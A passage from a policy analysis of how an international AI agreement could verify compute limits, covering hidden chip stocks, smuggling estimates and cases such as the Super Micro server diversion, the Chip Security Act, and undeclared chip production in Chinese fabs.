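| 3 | 72,900 | 1,970,000 | 0.02% |

The 10 percent failure rate is an assumption, since estimates of how long AI chips last differ widely. A hidden site might lose chips faster because it couldn't send them back to the manufacturer for repair. But even at 30 percent a year, effective capacity would still double annually. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel a threefold gain from algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving, failures of 10 percent a year would take 22 years to reduce the stock to 10,000.

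The result depends more on algorithmic progress. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency doubles every 8 months (range 5 to 14), or grows nearly threefold a year. Across that range, the hidden stock's effective capacity would grow 1.6-fold to 4.8-fold a year. Progress may be even faster for running finished models. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though cheaper hardware explains part of that.

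A hidden project might not benefit fully from this progress. It would have to learn of new methods, which companies increasingly keep to themselves. Some recent gains also come from coarser number formats, which don't always run faster on older chips. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

Aarne and Petrie use the relative decline to answer critics who say that better algorithms will defeat any limit on computing. They argue that the same advances also help those with the most chips, so the most capable models will stay in the largest declared data centers. The owners of those data centers can then use the models to build defenses against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement only has to govern the most capable models at any given time, and a hidden stock with 0.02 percent of world capacity hardly matters.

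This argument fails for an agreement that forbids a fixed level of capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after others build stronger ones, unless the defenses arrive. The argument is also weak for an agreement that halts AI development. With no new chips entering service, the hidden chips would keep their share of world capacity, and nobody would be training stronger models openly, so a secret project could move ahead of everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that such an agreement might slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but they don't estimate by how much.

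### One search or several

If no new chips escaped control, Koopmanschap and Barten's single search at the start would be enough as long as the threshold quantity stayed the same. Since it falls, an opening search gives assurance for a limited time:

*years of assurance = log(threshold quantity / largest stock the search could have missed) / log(2.7)*

Suppose the threshold quantity is 10,000 chips and the opening search could have missed a stock of 3,000. After about 15 months, those 3,000 chips, minus any that had failed, could do what 10,000 did at the start. If the search could have missed only 1,000, the assurance would last 2.3 years. To make it last five years, inspectors would have to rule out hidden stocks of more than 70 chips, which fit in nine servers. A census of 20 million chips is unlikely to be that thorough.

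The opening inventory therefore requires a search, and an agreement with a fixed limit on capability requires further searches for as long as it lasts. If an agreement instead covers only frontier AI and the world keeps adding chips, the searches could end after a few years.

Most of this work could be directed search. Where foreign makers kept good records, those records list a serial number and first buyer for every undeclared chip, and inspectors can keep following these leads for years after the census. Broad-area searches would be most useful in countries that make their own chips and control the sales records, because inspectors may have no leads on chips hidden there before the census.

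## Chips diverted through smuggling and false buyers

Premise 3 requires the record to follow every chip from one holder to the next. No country tracks chips this way yet, but US export controls come closest. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, so sellers have had to find out where their chips are going. Hundreds of thousands of chips have probably reached China anyway.

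An international agreement might do better, because its inspectors would have tools that US officials lack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that the Commerce Department had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. The department made only about 1,000 checks on buyers in 2021, for all the products it controls, and its yearly budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. Smugglers probably made $140 million from just three cases that journalists uncovered, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so officials there have no reason to report the sales.

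In other ways, export controls are an easier test than an agreement would be. In 2023, CNAS thought most smugglers were independent traders, not agents of a state. A government that broke an agreement could order its companies and customs officers to help smuggle chips. US officials also need to know only whether a chip is in a forbidden country, while inspectors under an agreement would need to know whether it is in a declared building.

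### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

In October 2023, CNAS guessed that hundreds of chips would reach China illegally that year, or possibly a few thousand. It had little evidence beyond reports of small underground markets. It also simulated a determined smuggling effort and concluded it could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

CNAS's second report estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its model covers two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and another in which a real cloud company buys large numbers of chips and sends some of them on to China. The model extrapolates from cases that reporters had found, so it could miss a route that nobody had noticed.

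As a cross-check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from alleged diversions in court papers and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives 700,000.

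The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also depends on two cases that account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. The second estimate is partly based on the CNAS model, so the agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China and excludes those Chinese customers use in other countries.

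C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted individual transactions instead of modeling the total. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identifies 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

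At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, all of this comes to roughly 500 chips. Epoch AI's estimate comes to 466,000. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and its university records covered just over six months. It says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. Even if Epoch AI's figure is several times too high, the comparison suggests that outsiders can see little of the trade in public documents.

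Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal possible smuggling without anyone inspecting a chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, but a gap of $3.2 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. The totals don't show which chips were involved or who bought them.

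Even 290,000 H100s, the low end of Epoch AI's range, could together complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 100 days. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners, so the total isn't evidence of a single hidden project. But none of the proposed agreements could work with nearly this many chips smuggled.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents listed it as the final user, but its staff had the servers repackaged and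 shipped to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were shipped there this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

The record therefore became false when Super Micro entered the buyer's name. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. Some may not have reached China, so Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of them did.

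The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), citing the indictment, reports that the growing orders worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who held up shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. False leases made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for all the servers it had ordered.

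The Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators set up thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouses where the servers were supposed to be, some of them for an audit in August 2025. One auditor never saw the replicas in person. According to KEYT, a California news station, he was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, while Sun sent photos and videos. When the Commerce Department sent its own officer in December 2025, the conspirators reused some of the replicas, with serial numbers attached.

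Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and a broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers. The buyer had nowhere to put so many machines, which was a simpler clue and presumably the reason it needed the false leases. The charges came almost two and a half years after the scheme began.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which says the three men deceived it.

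### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 fewer chips at its sites than it had imported, operated real data centers. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The missing chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Megaspeed had bought the chips, so the sales records were accurate. If it then diverted them, the record of where they were became false after delivery. The gap appeared only when Nvidia counted the machines at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the missing chips are. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center at the time, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all 50,000 having gone to China.

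US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in late November 2026. Singapore was still investigating then, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

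Megaspeed says it has cooperated with inspections and takes export laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could settle how many chips are missing, but under an international agreement the verifying body, rather than the company, would have to choose who counts them.

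C4ADS describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. If a chip register listed only the company's name, the entry would be accurate, but inspectors still wouldn't know who controls the chips.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The record can become false even before a chip is finished and numbered. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips. TSMC alerted the US government that month, and by April 2025 it faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters reports that CNAS cites.

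News reports traced the dies to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that government officials estimated there were more than two million dies. At 60 dies per wafer, as in the earlier example of a fab's output, that many dies would take more than 33,000 wafers and would have kept a production line busy for months.

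TSMC could have accounted for every wafer and still had the wrong final user on record. An examination of a finished Huawei product exposed the diversion to the public. A full chain of custody would have offered an earlier chance to catch it, because Sophgo would have had to show inspectors two million dies or the finished chips that contained them.

### How a false buyer keeps the accounts balanced

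A thief who takes chips from an honest owner leaves a gap that the owner will probably report. A false buyer reports that everything is in place. If the servers in the Super Micro case held eight chips each, Epoch AI's 80,000 chips would be 10,000 servers. The buyer's account would then read:

*0 in stock + 10,000 bought − 0 sold − 10,000 reported in the warehouse = 0*

The accounts balance even though the warehouse may contain no working servers. The discrepancy appears only if someone replaces the reported stock figure with an independent count of real machines. The dummies showed that inspectors have to test the machines as well as count them.

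Few such tests would have been necessary. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips weren't where its records put them, checking seven chips at random would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. At the Super Micro buyer's warehouse, a real test of any one dummy would have been enough.

CNAS proposed checks of this kind in October 2023, the month the Super Micro scheme allegedly began. Commerce would keep a register of exported chips and each year ask owners to mail in one chip in every 2,000, chosen at random and at short notice. With a million chips exported, this would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 chips within six months. CNAS put the cost at about $11 million a year. A buyer with 80,000 registered chips would have been asked for about 40 chips a year, and couldn't have sent a replica in place of any of them.

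The smugglers in these cases took so many chips from so few places that almost any honest physical check would have caught them. Smaller diversions would take far more checks to find.

Checks before delivery can also work. In another Department of Justice case, a chip manufacturer in early 2024 reviewed an order for servers, including 600 that would contain its chips. It couldn't verify the supposed user in Thailand, and the sale never went through. A later order for 500 servers, in the name of another Thai company, failed too.

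But such checks depend on the people who carry them out. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager whom they call the key figure in releasing the chips. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), any order of more than eight high-end servers was supposed to trigger a visit to the customer. Even so, 74 servers reached China, while another 56 never left Taiwan. In this case and Super Micro's, the accused include employees of the companies that were supposed to do the checking. An agreement would need inspectors who don't work for the seller or the buyer.

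Finding a discrepancy also doesn't recover the chips. A year after it became public that 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were missing, investigators were still trying to find out what had happened to them. Under the strong form of the argument, the verifying body could simply hold Megaspeed responsible. That might deter other companies, but any hidden data center that had the chips could keep running.

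### The Chip Security Act and other remedies

The main US proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The best-known option is a location check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

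The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), this version also allows physical methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a buyer could prepare for an audit. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the conspirators allegedly set up their dummies before an inspection.

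In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. The Chip Security Act was still being negotiated as part of the defense bill in November and had not become law by December 3. That day, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members wanted in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

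Even if it passes, the Act will cover only exported chips, so an international agreement would need a similar requirement for American data centers.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. Investigators can use a tracker to find where a shipment went when its paperwork is false. But officials have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, so trackers are a tool for directed search and can't replace a register.

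To improve enforcement, CNAS has urged the Commerce Department to require notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. It also wants Congress to reward whistleblowers. Employees, warehouse workers and shipping agents must have known about parts of the Super Micro scheme, and a reward might have persuaded one of them to report it sooner.

Transit countries could also help. In 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

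None of these measures would detect a customer who rents chips remotely, because the chips stay at their recorded location while someone else uses them. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 therefore requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The industry's objections

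Nvidia has resisted the Chip Security Act. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, a claim that Sun's guilty plea has since made hard to maintain. The company's more serious concern is trust in its chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the chips' security after the bill appeared. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches that could let outsiders get into them or shut them down.

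The bill doesn't require either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, cites a clause under which the bill cannot be read to require kill switches. The software would report only a chip's location, to within about 50 miles. The data would go to companies, which would have to notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These safeguards answer the technical objection, but a foreign customer may still distrust any reporting software that US law requires.

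Trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, have called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of their feasibility first. They want proof that the technology works on a global scale, which, as CAIS Action Fund points out, nobody can provide without deploying it. Nvidia has acknowledged that it could build such a system, and in November 2026 Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that the company had privately told one of the bill's sponsors the same. Nvidia further weakened the feasibility objection when it made its own location service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

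The groups also argue that many data centers have no outside network connection and couldn't respond to a location check. The bill lets these sites use on-site audits or a certificate from a US-based company that controls the chips instead. This makes the bill workable, but it relies on the kinds of evidence that failed in the Super Micro case, unless someone independent carries out the audits.

The remaining dispute is commercial. Industry groups warn that tracking could make American chips less competitive, and some buyers might turn to Huawei. CAIS Action Fund argues that the United States could safely sell to more countries if it knew where the chips were. Both effects are plausible, but Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, which limits how many customers would switch soon. The commercial objection would matter less under an international agreement, because Huawei's chips would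 have to be in the register too.

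## Chips made in domestic or undeclared fabs

Premise 2 is that every AI chip either came from a monitored fab or appears in the opening inventory. This is plausible for new chips from TSMC, because their supply chain is narrow and runs through several countries. It is harder to establish for chips made in China, where one government has authority over nearly every company whose records inspectors would want to compare. Huawei designs AI chips there, SMIC (the country's leading contract chipmaker) makes logic dies for them, and Chinese companies are starting to supply the memory.

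Baker distinguishes three ways to make chips that inspectors never count. A declared fab could report fewer chips than it makes, it could contain undeclared machines, or a government could keep an entire fab secret.

### Under-reporting, extra machines and secret fabs

Under-reporting a fab's output requires no construction, and a violator wouldn't have to hide much. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed of an H100 and contains two logic dies of roughly 400 square millimeters each. A threshold quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore about 20,000 of these chips, which contain 40,000 dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size. If 35 percent of the dies work and packaging spoils a fifth of those, making the 20,000 chips takes about 1,000 wafers.

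*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, SMIC could process 1,000 wafers in half a day.

Extra machines take more work to hide, but a violator might not need a secret room. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, where an automatic overhead track carries wafers between them. They work as a single fab, but US export controls treat them as separate buildings and restrict only one. If inspectors also treated them as separate, they could count every wafer that left one building by the gate and miss those that crossed the bridge. Inspectors would have to treat everything the track connects as one site.

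Baker proposes that intelligence agencies find secret fabs by looking for signs of construction, monitoring suppliers' sales, and using challenge inspections to check suspicious sites. A government could also build a fab openly but declare it as a plant for phone chips, or register it under a company with no visible link to the real owner. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building its own fabs through a growing network of shell companies.

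### How many AI chips China makes

Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips the country produces, and published figures for Huawei differ widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Patel et al. and Epoch AI both estimate 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds.

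| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure that Patel and colleagues reject | 200,000 | none | Ascend chips |
| Bloomberg's sources, via IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 | about 600,000 | the 910C only |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | all Ascends in 2025; for 2026, 910Cs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | all Ascends |

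The two estimates near 800,000 aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, which published the work by Patel and colleagues.

Much of the disagreement about 2026 comes from which chips each estimate includes. Epoch AI expects Chinese high-bandwidth memory to support only about 240,000 chips, close to the forecast by Patel and colleagues. It adds 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 that use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 that use memory smuggled in 2026. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

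The estimates for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 of the 910C alone, about 350,000 more than Bloomberg's sources imply. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, so the gap is around 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 28 times a threshold quantity of 10,000. Some of it may come from counting shipments in one case and production in the other. But outsiders can't tell how much, and the gap is large enough to hide a stock several times the threshold quantity.

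Inspectors would need a far more precise estimate. Epoch AI converts its 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents. To detect a loss of 10,000 of these with the error rates used earlier, sigma could be at most 3,040, or about 0.35 percent of the year's output. People with access to the fabs and their records might achieve that by tracing individual chips, but an intelligence agency working from satellite images and market rumors couldn't.

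Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

### How low yields and unusual memory help a violator

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer:

*yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)*

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip. If 70 percent of these chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies made with the same process would work. The same calculation gives a yield of about 35 percent for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimeter dies.

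A small improvement in the process therefore raises the yield of AI chips a lot. If 80 percent of the phone chips work instead of 70, the yield for the Ascend die rises from 35 to 52 percent. A fab that had made this improvement and kept reporting the old figure could hide a third of its good dies. TSMC would find this harder to hide, because its process is mature and outsiders know roughly what yield to expect. SMIC's 7-nanometer-class lines produce substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, according to Tom's Hardware, and they are still improving.

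SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC. At that pace, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have 80,000 in progress instead of 30,000, and inspectors would have to account for all of them.

Inspectors could normally compare reported dies with the memory that packagers used, but this works poorly for half of Huawei's output in 2026. That half consists of 750,000 chips with slower memory, a version of the Ascend 950 called the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks their memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, produces LPDDR in large volumes, so a few thousand missing units would be hard to notice. However, the slower memory makes the 950PR a worse choice for a hidden data center. Huawei designed it mainly to process users' prompts,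 and Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for the newest training methods.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to track when its maker is unknown. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume, while Huawei ships its own without naming the source. Inspectors would have to find Huawei's supplier before they could compare the two companies' records.

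A government can also stockpile parts before counting begins. When the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, companies had about a month to comply. In that month Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China bought 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei also had a reserve of dies that TSMC had made for a front company. The opening inventory would therefore have to include loose dies and memory stacks, or a violator could turn them into chips that no monitored fab had reported.

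### What a secret fab would need

A violator that can't cheat at its declared fabs might build a secret one. It would need machines to print circuits on wafers, deposit and etch thin layers of material, and measure and test the results. These machines need a clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers, as well as ultrapure water, special gases and constant, steady power. The dies would then need memory and a packaging line.

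Chipmaking machines are the easiest part of a fab to trace because few companies make them. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on this equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. But sales records for machines, like those for chips, can list the wrong buyer. Patel and colleagues suspect that Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment. They add that Japan and the Netherlands don't control re-exports the way the United States does, so a restricted machine can reach China through another country.

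Construction is also hard to hide. In 2025, satellite images showed that Huawei had quickly built several large facilities in Shenzhen, according to a Financial Times report cited in Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*. Such images can reveal a fab-sized plant under construction, but not which chips it will make.

Tracking materials is less useful. Scher and Thiergart include raw materials and clean-room parts among the things an international body could track, but they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Fabs of every kind use silicon wafers and process gases. Electricity use isn't specific either, since a steady load could come from many kinds of factory.

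People may be the greatest risk to a secret project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and they suggest checking that these people aren't working on forbidden projects. They consider a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build and think whistleblower programs might be enough to expose one.

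A recent Chinese project offers evidence both that chipmaking work can be hidden and that it can leak. China can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, quoting Reuters, says a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype of China's own in early 2025, which filled nearly an entire factory floor. Semafor reports that former ASML engineers built it under false names, with parts from older ASML machines. Some staff slept on site and had limited phone access. The project stayed out of the news until after the prototype was finished, when people close to it talked to Reuters.

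### Whether secret fabs are easier to find than secret data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret fabs aren't a pressing problem. A fab for frontier AI chips is so large and complex that nobody could build one covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. As the threshold quantity falls, a violator could use a smaller and simpler fab. But they argue that this fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data center it supplied, so searches for hidden data centers would fail before controls on fabs did.

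This argument is strong for most countries, which have no chip industry. It is weaker for China, partly because a violator doesn't need the newest chips. Nvidia's A100, which Rahman found well suited to hidden networks of small clusters, was made with a 7-nanometer process. SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, by printing each layer in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet equipment. Patel and colleagues say one of ASML's older machines, which Chinese fabs can still buy, can make such chips and probably finer ones if cost and waste don't matter. A government that wanted a secret stock might accept the cost and waste.

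A secret fab wouldn't have to be large by industry standards either. If it processed 100 wafers a month with the yields assumed above, it could make 10,000 H100-equivalents in ten months. That rate is less than 0.2 percent of SMIC's forecast capacity for advanced chips. The owner would still need at least one of every essential machine and the engineers to run them, so a fab's complexity is a bigger obstacle to secret production than its size.

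Foreign suppliers may also become less important. Huawei created SiCarrier to copy foreign chipmaking machines, and Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that China has begun producing its own deep-ultraviolet tools. If a secret fab could buy all its machines from domestic suppliers, it would not appear in the order books of ASML or its Japanese and American counterparts.

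Extreme-ultraviolet machines will take longer. The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Newser. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to be limited to circuits about as dense as those of a 5-nanometer process. These delays matter for competition with Nvidia, but a violation would still be possible with 7-nanometer chips.

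Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison with data centers still seems right in most cases. Both need a building, power and cooling, but a fab also needs rare machines and specialists, and usually takes years to build. If a Chinese-made chip then takes eight months to finish, inspectors have a long time to notice the fab before it supplies anything. The exceptions are a slow line, which might draw less power than the data center it eventually fills, and a line inside a declared plant that makes phone chips, where the clean rooms, deliveries and engineers would have an innocent explanation.

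A government that already has advanced fabs can divert half a day's output from one of them much more easily than it can build another in secret. Inspectors should probably worry first about declared fabs under-reporting their output, since a secret fab becomes attractive only when inspectors monitor the declared ones well.

### What the remedies ask of a state

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most detailed rules on chip production. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every step from the fab to the data center, including memory, testing and packaging. It would also track the sale of chipmaking machines and stop production at fabs it couldn't monitor. The body would answer to a council whose first members would be the United States and China.

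Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, because this would keep controls on fabs useful as the threshold quantity falls. There are fewer machines than chips, and most are too large to carry away. But inspectors would also need an opening inventory of machines, which would have the same gaps as the one for chips because Chinese companies have been stockpiling equipment for years.

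The draft treaty would restrict AI chipmaking equipment more tightly than AI chips. Members could usually sell each other chips, but any transfer of the equipment, even within one country, would need the agreement of the whole council. The stated reason is that chips last only a few years, while a fab could supply a country long after it left the treaty. This rule would let the United States veto a delivery from a Chinese toolmaker to a Chinese fab. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, so a country with less advanced fabs would have to accept that they might not catch up.

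**Inspectors at fabs.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could do more than count chips. They could also confirm that a fab makes only approved designs or stays below a maximum output. The draft treaty cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections of former missile plants for 13 years and let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that left. But missile plants had fewer commercial secrets to protect than fabs do. Inspectors at SMIC would see its yields and which foreign machines it had obtained despite US controls. China would be unlikely to admit them without a promise that the United States wouldn't use what they learned to enforce its sanctions.

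**Halting fabs.** If the technical body couldn't monitor a fab, the fab would have to stop making AI chips until the body approved new arrangements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out that inspectors could verify a complete shutdown from outside, using satellite images and electricity readings. A partial halt is harder to verify. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone chips, and if those lines kept running, someone would have to inspect the wafers. The draft acknowledges that even a ban on all new AI chips would require some monitoring for this reason.

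Council members could also abuse the power to halt production. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could keep SMIC's AI production closed by blocking its approval. China could do the same to a fab that supplied American companies. This mutual threat might encourage both sides to be reasonable, but it could also cause the agreement to collapse at the first serious dispute.

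The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand the stock a little. A cap would make the accounts easier to keep, because the stock would grow slowly. It would also reduce how many chips a country could accumulate before leaving the agreement. But every producer would lose sales, and Nvidia and TSMC would lose by far the most.

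### Searching for fabs instead of data centers

If the opening inventory is good and inspectors monitor the declared fabs, a new hidden data center of any size needs either diverted chips or chips from a secret fab. Part of the search for data centers then becomes a search for secret fabs, which is a much smaller task because there are far fewer fabs than data centers. Inspectors could start by checking large industrial buildings under construction and the customers of a few dozen equipment makers.

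Some of the search for secret fabs would still have to start without a lead, because the chip accounts can't reveal them. The accounts for chipmaking machines could provide a lead if a declared lithography machine went missing, but not if a domestic toolmaker built one and never declared it. Someone would therefore have to keep watching for new fabs even when the accounts showed nothing missing.

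Inspectors who discover a fab during construction can prevent the violation. If they discover it after a year of production, the chips may already be in a data center, which inspectors would also have to search for. They could at least learn from the fab's records and staff how many chips to look for and where the shipments went.

### If a chip producer stays outside

The draft treaty assumes that China has joined, so it presents chip monitoring as quite feasible and mentions China's own supply chain only as a caveat. If China stayed out, inspectors would have no access to SMIC's fabs, and premise 2 would be false for every chip they made. Epoch AI's estimate of that output for 2026 is 88 times a threshold quantity of 10,000.

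The members' main response would be an embargo. Under the draft, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips (made with a 28-nanometer process or better). These countries could still rent monitored chips in member states, though the draft suggests that members could end this too. Access to chips is meant to persuade countries to join.

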